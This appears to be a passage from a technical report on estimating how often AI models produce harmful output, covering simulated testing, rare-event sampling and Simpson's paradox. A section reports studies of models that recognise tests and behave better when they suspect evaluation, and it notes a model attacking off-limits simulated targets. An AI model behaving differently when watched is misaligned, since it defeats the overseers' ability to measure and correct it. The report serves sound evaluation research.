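Other companies use simulation for more modest purposes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations before customers use them. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Tools that could change anything return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover side effects. A batch of 100 is also too small to measure rare harms, since a batch with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

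### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested, and this would make the measured rate too low. If a share a of the conversations makes the model suspect a test, its rate is

r = a × r(suspects) + (1 − a) × r(does not suspect)

Suppose a model produces harmful output 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 99% of the time during testing, the measured rate would be 0.11%. In live use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate would be 0.96%, almost nine times as high, and a larger test would not close that gap.

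Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test or from live use. Two other judges searched the model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Live traffic |
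|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its errors on live traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for live ones. The other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their live values.

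This is good evidence that real prefixes remove the most obvious clues. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. In an actual forecast, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect the change in style. The first measure also shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it does so unprompted while answering.

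Later results with coding agents are less reassuring. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

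The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may partly reflect behavior specific to Astra. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was about equally common in simulated and live use. One commenter in a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' work suggests that failed tool calls and other surprises lead models to reason that they may be in a test, even in live use.

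It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The normal tests might therefore have made the model look safer than it is. But this suspicion may also be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would help in live use too. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, again with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

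Outside evaluators have been more cautious about Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated targets that were off limits, but often considered that they might not be real. The rate measured in those tests could instead be too high.

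### Forecasts without access to private traffic

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat's public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then used the replies to forecast rates in deployment. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

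Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but usually not to show whether a new model is 50% worse than the last.

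The errors also differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. They were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat has few agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

In this larger comparison, hiding the model's reasoning from the judge again had a modest effect on average. The error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

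Even these results may be better than an outsider could achieve. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the live product's safety systems, which someone using a model through an API may not have. They also knew the live rates, so they could see which forecasts were wrong. An outsider would get a forecast for each category without knowing whether it was nearly right or off by a factor of ten.

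Public conversations may be more useful for comparing companies, because every model can answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

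That agreement is striking because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share that bias.

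Developers can also run outsiders' analyses on private data. Anthropic let outside partners write their own research questions and try them on WildChat before any analysis of Claude users' conversations. Outsiders then have a say in what to measure without receiving the conversations, but they still rely on the developer to run the analysis.

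## How are very rare harmful outputs estimated?

Researchers can sample from a distribution in which harmful outputs are more common and correct for the difference, or they can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. The first approach has worked well for individual prompts on small models. Estimates that must also account for rare prompts are much less reliable, and no method covers kinds of use missing from its test prompts.

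Ordinary sampling requires too many outputs to measure very rare harms. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million outputs with no harmful ones, by the rule of three. OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000. Such rates still matter because a product that writes a billion replies a day would produce 1,000 harmful ones a day at a rate of one in a million.

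### Rare prompts and rare answers

A harmful output can be rare because few people send the prompt that leads to it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to a common prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can draw many different answers. The query risk of a prompt x, written Q(x), is the probability that an answer to it is harmful. The conditional rate is the average query risk over all the prompts in a context:

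r(c) = Σ v(x) × Q(x)

Here v(x) is the share of the context's prompts that are x, and a "prompt" includes the conversation so far.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a query risk of 0.1, and all the others have a query risk of 1 in 100 million. The dangerous prompt contributes 0.00001 × 0.1, or 1 in a million, to the conditional rate, and the others together contribute about 1 in 100 million. The conditional rate is therefore 1.01 per million, and 99% of it comes from the dangerous prompt. Another context would have the same rate if every prompt in it had a query risk of 1.01 per million.

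A test that draws one answer to each of a million random prompts can't distinguish these contexts, because it has a 64% chance of finding at least one harmful output in either. If the test instead draws a million answers from only 1,000 random prompts, 1,000 from each, the chance is still 64% in the context with equal risks. In the other context it is only about 2%, because 99% of such tests would not include the dangerous prompt.

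Someone who sends the dangerous prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for ten prompts in the context with equal risks. A developer could remove 99% of the harm in the dangerous prompt's context by fixing the model's response to that prompt, but the context with equal risks has no such prompt to fix.

### Importance sampling

For a prompt with a query risk of 1 in 10,000, a precise estimate from direct sampling would take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues instead draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. This is importance sampling, and the estimate from k answers is

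Q̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ)

where h(yᵢ) is 1 if answer yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer to the prompt, and g(yᵢ) is the probability that the copy does.

The estimate is unbiased because the copy's probabilities cancel out. The average value of one term, over all the answers the copy could give, is

Σ g(y) × h(y) × p(y) / g(y) = Σ h(y) × p(y) = Q(x)

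This requires g(y) to be above zero for every harmful answer that the original model can give.

Suppose the copy answers harmfully half the time, and its harmful answers occur in the same proportions as the original's. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, so it has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers would be harmful, which gives an estimate of (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be about 4.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need five million answers for the same precision.

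Real copies are less convenient. The variance of the estimate is

Var = (1/k) × [ Σ h(y) × p(y)² / g(y) − Q(x)² ]

The sum becomes very large if the copy almost never gives some harmful answer that the original gives more often, because g(y) is in the denominator. Suppose the original gives two types of harmful answer, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The copy gives one type half the time and the other once in a million answers. In 99.95% of tests with 500 answers, the type the copy rarely gives would not appear, and the estimate would be about half the true risk. In most of the remaining tests, it would appear once with a weight of 50, making the estimate 0.1, a thousand times too high. As with a risk score that misses a whole kind of harm, the problem would not show up in the standard error, which would still appear to be 4.5% in nearly every test.

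Long answers make this worse, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the ratio were 1.05 at every token, a 200-token answer would have a weight of about 17,000. A more strongly altered copy gives more harmful answers but also tends to differ more from the original, so the best amount of alteration balances these two effects. The variance would be zero if g(y) were proportional to h(y) × p(y), but constructing that distribution requires already knowing the query risk.

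Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so false flags can still make a very small query risk look much larger than it is.

### How well it worked

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested their method on the five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests described earlier. They used a tenth of the requests to choose an altered copy of each model, then used that copy for every request. Estimates from 1,000 of the copy's answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 answers sampled directly from the original model. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate risks near 1 in 10,000.

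The direct estimates are a weak standard of comparison for query risks around 1 in 10,000. At that risk, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. If it contains one, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, including cases where the direct estimate was too low. The evidence is therefore better for risks of 1 in 1,000 or more. Some published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and direct sampling could not feasibly check them.

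Importance sampling also worked for harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. In tests of two models with 20 questions for each behaviour, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Making the altered copy requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and to longer conversations, which would also require a model of how users respond.

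As Angell and colleagues describe, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses another sampling method, which makes a series of random changes to answers in a way that favours rare ones. Its experiments measured unusual levels of readability in a model trained on simple stories, so they are not evidence about harm.

### Different wordings of the same request

To find out how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways. The rewordings were not attempts to trick the model being tested, and most kept the original meaning, but they often changed the estimated query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

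The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the effect was large. For 100 of the requests, the table shows how often 100 direct answers included at least one that the judge called harmful.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The query risk of one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of the request. If users used each of the 26 wordings of the Phi-4 request equally often, and only the riskiest wording ever drew a harmful answer, the average risk would still be about 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the risk of the original wording.

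### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer who has estimated the query risks of a random sample of prompts can use them to predict the risks of future prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a query risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% to estimate F and treating the other 70% as future prompts. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The split was random, so nearly every request had wordings in both parts. The second part was also only 2.3 times as large as the first.

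A harder problem is to predict risks higher than any in the sample. If none of 1,000 test prompts has a query risk above τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the formula gives a zero chance of a higher risk however many prompts users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this with extreme value theory, which describes how the highest values in a sample grow with its size. They convert each query risk into a score:

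ψ = −ln(−ln Q)

They assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. This is how the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves, one of the three families that extreme value theory allows for the highest values. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a  and  Qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

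Qₙ is the query risk that one prompt in n reaches, and it is the forecast of the highest risk among n prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 reaches a query risk of 1 in a million and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and it gives these forecasts:

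| Number of prompts, n | Forecast of the highest query risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Researchers can use this method even if no test prompt has produced a harmful answer, as long as they can calculate each prompt's small chance of producing one. This helps when producing severe failures is itself dangerous. But the forecasts depend heavily on a few scores and on the straight-line trend continuing far beyond them.

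### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast risks among much larger numbers of prompts. Their method fits a line to the highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table shows the factor by which each forecast was typically off.

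| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 47× | 235× |
| Share of prompts with a risk above a chosen threshold | 6× | 4,500× |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19× | 330× |

The extreme-value method was much more accurate, but its errors were still large. Its forecasts of the highest query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the table, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. With more test prompts the typical error fell, reaching a factor of 16 to 29 at 1,000 prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so they were less likely to give false reassurance.

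Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because this takes far less computation than sampling full answers. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the query risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a relevant keyword. Their forecasts of the highest risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for simply reusing the highest risk found in the test. Many of the risks in this experiment were already large, which left less room for error because a probability can't exceed 1. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the query risks for such forecasts.

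The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a reply to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. This is a narrow measure of harm, but it shows that the method can underestimate the probability of harmful outputs on natural prompts, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

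Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The line may bend beyond the test scores, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. The second problem arises in the earlier example, in which one prompt in 100,000 has a query risk of 0.1. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss that kind of prompt 99% of the time. If the other prompts' risks varied only slightly around 1 in 100 million, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would stay near that level. But 100,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous prompt, whose risk is about ten million times higher.

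Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line, because a better forecasting formula can't help if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making a typical error about eight times smaller. On the toxic prompts, where they changed a small model as little as possible, the squared error fell by a median factor of only 3.3. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the range of prompts a commercial assistant receives.

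### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) study rare prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using models that always choose the most likely next token. This removes randomness from the answers, so each input either produces a specified target token or doesn't. Each input's query risk is therefore 0 or 1, and the task is to estimate the share of inputs where it is 1.

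Researchers tested estimation methods on very small models, with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of artificial input, such as random strings of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities of output tokens, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to estimate these probabilities by direct sampling.

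Two of their estimators apply importance sampling to inputs instead of answers. They use the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the target, to favour inputs that seem more likely to produce it, and then weight each result by the input's original probability. One estimator treats each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can account for combinations of tokens. It did better on the larger models.

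Their other two estimators don't need to find an input that produces the target. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activations for n inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in a billion. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and the estimate is wrong if they do.

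Importance sampling was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. An estimate of zero is falsely reassuring, while an overestimate may be acceptable when missing a catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm.

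Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a stricter one, and so on for six stages, the final probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each stage needs only enough samples to estimate a probability of about 0.1. Their version, which works on the model's internal activations, was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more between targets. Its estimates can also be far too low when its assumed distribution of activations doesn't match the real one.

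*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method turns random numbers into token strings and searches in stages for strings that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. In some cases, 200 model calls were enough for an estimate. Such answers waste computing power rather than hurt users, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often these answers occur in deployment.

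### Kinds of use missing from the test

The methods need different information about prompts. Importance sampling over answers can estimate the query risk of a given prompt without any such information, but calculating r(c) also requires each prompt's share of traffic. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling needs a formula for the probability of every possible input, which they get by choosing each token independently. Real messages don't follow such a formula, though Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate language model to generate more realistic inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and future prompts are random draws from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when it changes.

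A new kind of use violates this assumption. Suppose one message in 10,000 after a model's release comes from a use that nobody had tried before, with an average query risk of 1%. This use would add one harmful output per million messages, enough to double a rate of one in a million. Its prompts had zero probability in the old traffic, so importance sampling would give them zero weight even if a researcher found them. The extreme-value line would not include their scores.

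Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. This might reveal a harm that doesn't appear in ordinary traffic, but the measured rate would apply only to that artificial distribution. Converting it into a deployment rate would require knowing how common the new use will become. Attackers' use is especially hard to predict because they can change their prompts in response to the model. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure the highest query risks after release and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This method can account for a new use only after people have started it.

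## How can a model be less harmful in every context and more harmful overall?

A new model can have a lower harmful-output rate than the old one in every context and still have a higher overall rate, if more of its use falls in risky contexts. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox or a Simpson reversal. It can happen because the overall rate depends on how use is divided among contexts as well as on the rate in each context.

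Suppose the invented model from earlier has a successor with a 20% lower harmful-output rate in both contexts. People like how it handles personal problems and bring it more of them, so sensitive use grows from 1% to 2% of all use. Rates and contributions are per 100,000 outputs.

| Context | Old: share of use | Old: rate | Old: contribution | New: share of use | New: rate | New: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
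| Ordinary | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 98% | 8 | 7.84 |
| Sensitive | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 800 | 16 |
| All use | 100% | | 19.9 | 100% | | 23.84 |

The overall rate rises by about 20%, from 19.9 to 23.84 harmful outputs per 100,000, although the rate in each context falls by 20%. Ordinary use contributes about 2 fewer harmful outputs, but sensitive use contributes 6 more because it has doubled while its rate has fallen by only 20%.

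If w is the share of use that is sensitive, the new model's overall rate is 8 × (1 − w) + 800 × w, or 8 + 792w. This equals the old model's 19.9 when w = 11.9/792, or about 1.5%. Above that share, the new model is more harmful overall. An increase of half a percentage point in w is therefore enough to cancel the improvement, and a developer who tracks only the most common topics could easily miss it.

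### The conditions for a reversal

In what follows, the new model has the lower rate in every context. A reversal then requires the two models to have different context mixes. If both have the mix w(c), the difference between their overall rates is

R(new) − R(old) = Σ w(c) × (r_new(c) − r_old(c))

Every context in use adds a negative term, so the new model must also have the lower overall rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a medical example of the same result. If a treatment helps both men and women, it must also help in the combined data, as long as the treated and untreated groups have the same proportion of men.

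When a developer runs two models on the same prefixes, both models have the same context mix, so the comparison can't show a reversal. A reversal can still appear after release, when each model has its own traffic.

With only two contexts, use must also shift towards the one where the new model has the higher harmful-output rate. If the mix of use stayed the same, the new model's overall rate would be lower than the old model's, and it can rise from there only if that context's share grows.

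The two models' rates must also overlap, meaning that the new model's highest conditional rate is above the old model's lowest. An average can't be higher than its highest value or lower than its lowest, so

R(new) ≤ highest r_new(c)  and  R(old) ≥ lowest r_old(c)

R(new) can be greater than R(old) only if the new model's highest rate in any context is greater than the old model's lowest. In the example, these rates are 800 and 10. If the new model's rate in the sensitive context had been 9, no change in use could have made it more harmful overall than the old model.

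Conversely, if the two models' ranges of rates overlap, some pair of context mixes makes the new model more harmful overall, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Mittal (1991). This happens, for example, when almost all of the new model's use is in its riskiest context and almost all of the old model's use is in its safest. AI assistants probably have overlapping rates most of the time, since rates can differ more than tenfold between topics and successive models often differ by much less.

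A more precise condition applies when every conditional rate changes by the same factor k, where k is less than 1. The new overall rate is then

R(new) = Σ w_new(c) × k × r_old(c) = k × Σ w_new(c) × r_old(c)

Dividing by k shows that R(new) is greater than R(old) exactly when

Σ w_new(c) × r_old(c) > R(old) / k

The left side is the overall rate that the old model would have had with the new mix. In the example it is 29.8, and the right side is 19.9/0.8, or about 24.9, so there is a reversal. The same formula gives the improvement a developer needs to keep the overall rate from rising. If sensitive use doubles from 1% to 2%, k must be at most 19.9/29.8, or about 0.67, which means that every conditional rate would have to fall by about a third.

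### A real case

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, confirmed cases were more likely to be fatal in Italy than in China, but not among patients of the same age. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares Chinese data from 17 February 2020 with Italian data from 9 March.

| Age | Italy: deaths / cases | Italy: fatality rate | China: deaths / cases | China: fatality rate |
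|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0 / 43 | 0% | 0 / 416 | 0% |
| 10–19 | 0 / 85 | 0% | 1 / 549 | 0.2% |
| 20–29 | 0 / 296 | 0% | 7 / 3,619 | 0.2% |
| 30–39 | 0 / 470 | 0% | 18 / 7,600 | 0.2% |
| 40–49 | 1 / 891 | 0.1% | 38 / 8,571 | 0.4% |
| 50–59 | 3 / 1,453 | 0.2% | 130 / 10,008 | 1.3% |
| 60–69 | 37 / 1,471 | 2.5% | 309 / 8,583 | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 114 / 1,785 | 6.4% | 312 / 3,918 | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 202 / 1,532 | 13.2% | 208 / 1,408 | 14.8% |
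| All ages | 357 / 8,026 | 4.4% | 1,023 / 44,672 | 2.3% |

Italy had the lower rate in every age group except the youngest, where neither country had any deaths. Its overall rate was almost twice China's because about 60% of Italy's confirmed cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's. The age groups correspond to deployment contexts, and the countries to the two models.

The reversal didn't last. By 12 March, the Italian fatality rates had risen to 9.6% for people in their seventies and 17.0% for those over 80, both above the Chinese rates. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the change coincided with the reported collapse of the health system in parts of Italy. They also warn that fatality rates among confirmed cases depend on who gets tested.

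### History and frequency

The statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described similar effects in 1899 and 1903, but the paradox takes its name from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. In Simpson's example, the overall difference disappeared rather than reversed. Half of the patients recovered whether or not they were treated, yet treated patients recovered more often among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%). Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, as Dai and Wang note in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025). Blyth also pointed out that different weights cause the reversal, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014). For AI outputs, the weights are the shares of a model's outputs that come from each context.

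Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated how often reversals occur in random tables. In this report's terms, such a table has eight cells, one for each combination of two models, two contexts and two outcomes (harmful or harmless). The cells' shares add up to 1, and every possible set of shares is equally likely. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) reports that Pavlides and Perlman found a reversal in one table in 60 by experiment and supported the result with a proof by Hadjicostas. In half of all random tables, one model has the lower rate in both contexts. Of those tables, one in 30 shows a reversal.

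This estimate doesn't show how often reversals occur between real models. In the random tables, half of all outputs are harmful on average and the contexts differ no more than the models do, whereas in the invented example the contexts differ by a factor of 100 and the models by 20%. The estimate also depends on how the random tables are drawn. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) found that reversals become rarer when tables with more equal cells are more likely to be drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that researchers can divide real data in many ways, but the calculation covers only one fixed division. For the two invented models, the chance of a reversal is the chance that sensitive use grows by more than about half.

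### How the division into contexts changes the result

A reversal can appear or disappear depending on how finely the analyst divides use into contexts. Suppose the analyst splits sensitive use into everyday distress and acute crisis, and then splits each into early and late turns of a conversation. The table shows the same two models' rates per 100,000 outputs at each level of detail.

| Context | Old: share of use | Old: rate | New: share of use | New: rate | Less harmful model |
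|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 10 | 98% | 8 | New |
| Sensitive | 1% | 1,000 | 2% | 800 | New |
| Distress | 0.5% | 500 | 1.6% | 600 | Old |
| Crisis | 0.5% | 1,500 | 0.4% | 1,600 | Old |
| Distress, early turns | 0.4% | 250 | 0.96% | 200 | New |
| Distress, late turns | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.64% | 1,200 | New |
| Crisis, early turns | 0.4% | 1,000 | 0.24% | 800 | New |
| Crisis, late turns | 0.1% | 3,500 | 0.16% | 2,800 | New |

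When use is divided into ordinary and sensitive contexts, the new model is less harmful in both but more harmful overall. This reversal disappears when sensitive use is split into distress and crisis, because the new model is more harmful in each. Its rate for sensitive use as a whole is lower only because crisis makes up a fifth of its sensitive use, compared with half for the old model.

With five contexts, the new model is again less harmful in every context and more harmful overall. Its rate is 20% lower for both early and late turns, but late turns are riskier and now make up 40% of outputs in both distress and crisis, up from 20%. The overall rates remain 19.9 for the old model and 23.84 for the new one.

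Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of additional factors, they can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time they add one. They represent each group as an arrow whose slope is the ratio of successes to failures. Dividing a group in two replaces its arrow with two arrows that add up to it, one steeper and one flatter. By choosing the slopes, they can make both parts of the group that is better overall worse than the matching parts of the other group.

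In one example, one treatment succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. After the first division, the treatment with the higher overall rate does worse in both groups, succeeding 20% of the time against 35% in one and 89% against 94% in the other. It does better in all four groups after the second division and worse in all eight after the third.

The proof shows that such data can exist but doesn't show that they are common. One of the eight groups contains less than 0.3% of the first treatment's cases. That share is usually too small to compare two models on a rare harm.

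Anyone who claims that a model is less harmful "in every context" should list the contexts. The analyst should also choose them before seeing the results, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing use into contexts may find one that favours either model. The finest division isn't necessarily the right one. Which comparison to trust depends on the decision being made and on why the mix of contexts changed.

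### Masking

The overall rate can also improve while the rate in one context gets worse, which is called masking. This can happen even if the context mix stays the same. Suppose sensitive use stays at 1% of all use, the ordinary rate falls from 10 to 4 per 100,000, and the sensitive rate rises from 1,000 to 1,300. The overall rate falls by about 15%, from 19.9 to about 17.0, while people in sensitive situations get harmful outputs 30% more often.

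In a Simpson reversal, the new model is less harmful in every context but more harmful overall, or the reverse. In masking, it is less harmful in some contexts and more harmful in others, and the overall result depends on which changes contribute more. The two are easy to confuse because in both, the overall result conflicts with the result in at least one context.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, use the name "Simpson's paradox" for a case of masking. They trained three small language models to show less gender bias, then tested whether this affected other kinds of bias. Their test, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous. Their text doesn't contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "not answerable" or similar. The other half are clear,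 because the text identifies the right person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about physical appearance, before and after training.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 → 77.8 | 47.3 → 72.5 | 68.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 43.3 | 68.0 → 88.2 | 62.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 → 85.7 | 66.9 → 75.6 | 77.5 → 80.7 |

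All three models improved overall and on clear questions but got worse on ambiguous ones, so this isn't a Simpson reversal. The mix of questions also hardly changed, so it couldn't have reversed differences of this size.

The deterioration still matters because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question means that the model picked a person without evidence, which is close to what people usually mean by bias. Mistral 7B's error rate on these questions rose from 11.2% before training to 22.3% after. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that many of the earlier errors on clear questions may have come from excessive caution. If so, the models became more willing to name a person whether or not the text supported an answer, which reduced errors on clear questions and increased them on ambiguous ones.

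### Reversals from a change of unit

The comparison between two models can also reverse when harmful outputs are counted per conversation instead of per turn. Suppose the old model produces 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns and its conversations last five turns, which gives about 50 per 100,000 conversations. If the new model produces 8 per 100,000 turns, 20% fewer than the old model, but its conversations last eight turns, it produces about 64 per 100,000 conversations, 28% more than the old model.

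The models would have the same rate per conversation if the new model's conversations lasted 50/8, or 6.25, turns. This comparison does not divide conversations by context. The rate per conversation is the rate per turn multiplied by the number of turns, so a model with a lower rate per turn can have a higher rate per conversation if its conversations are long enough.

These figures count harmful outputs. If some conversations contain several, the number of affected conversations is lower. For example, if affected conversations with the new model averaged 1.5 harmful turns, about 43 per 100,000 conversations would be affected. If the old model's affected conversations had only one harmful turn each, the new model would also be less harmful when measured by the share of conversations affected.

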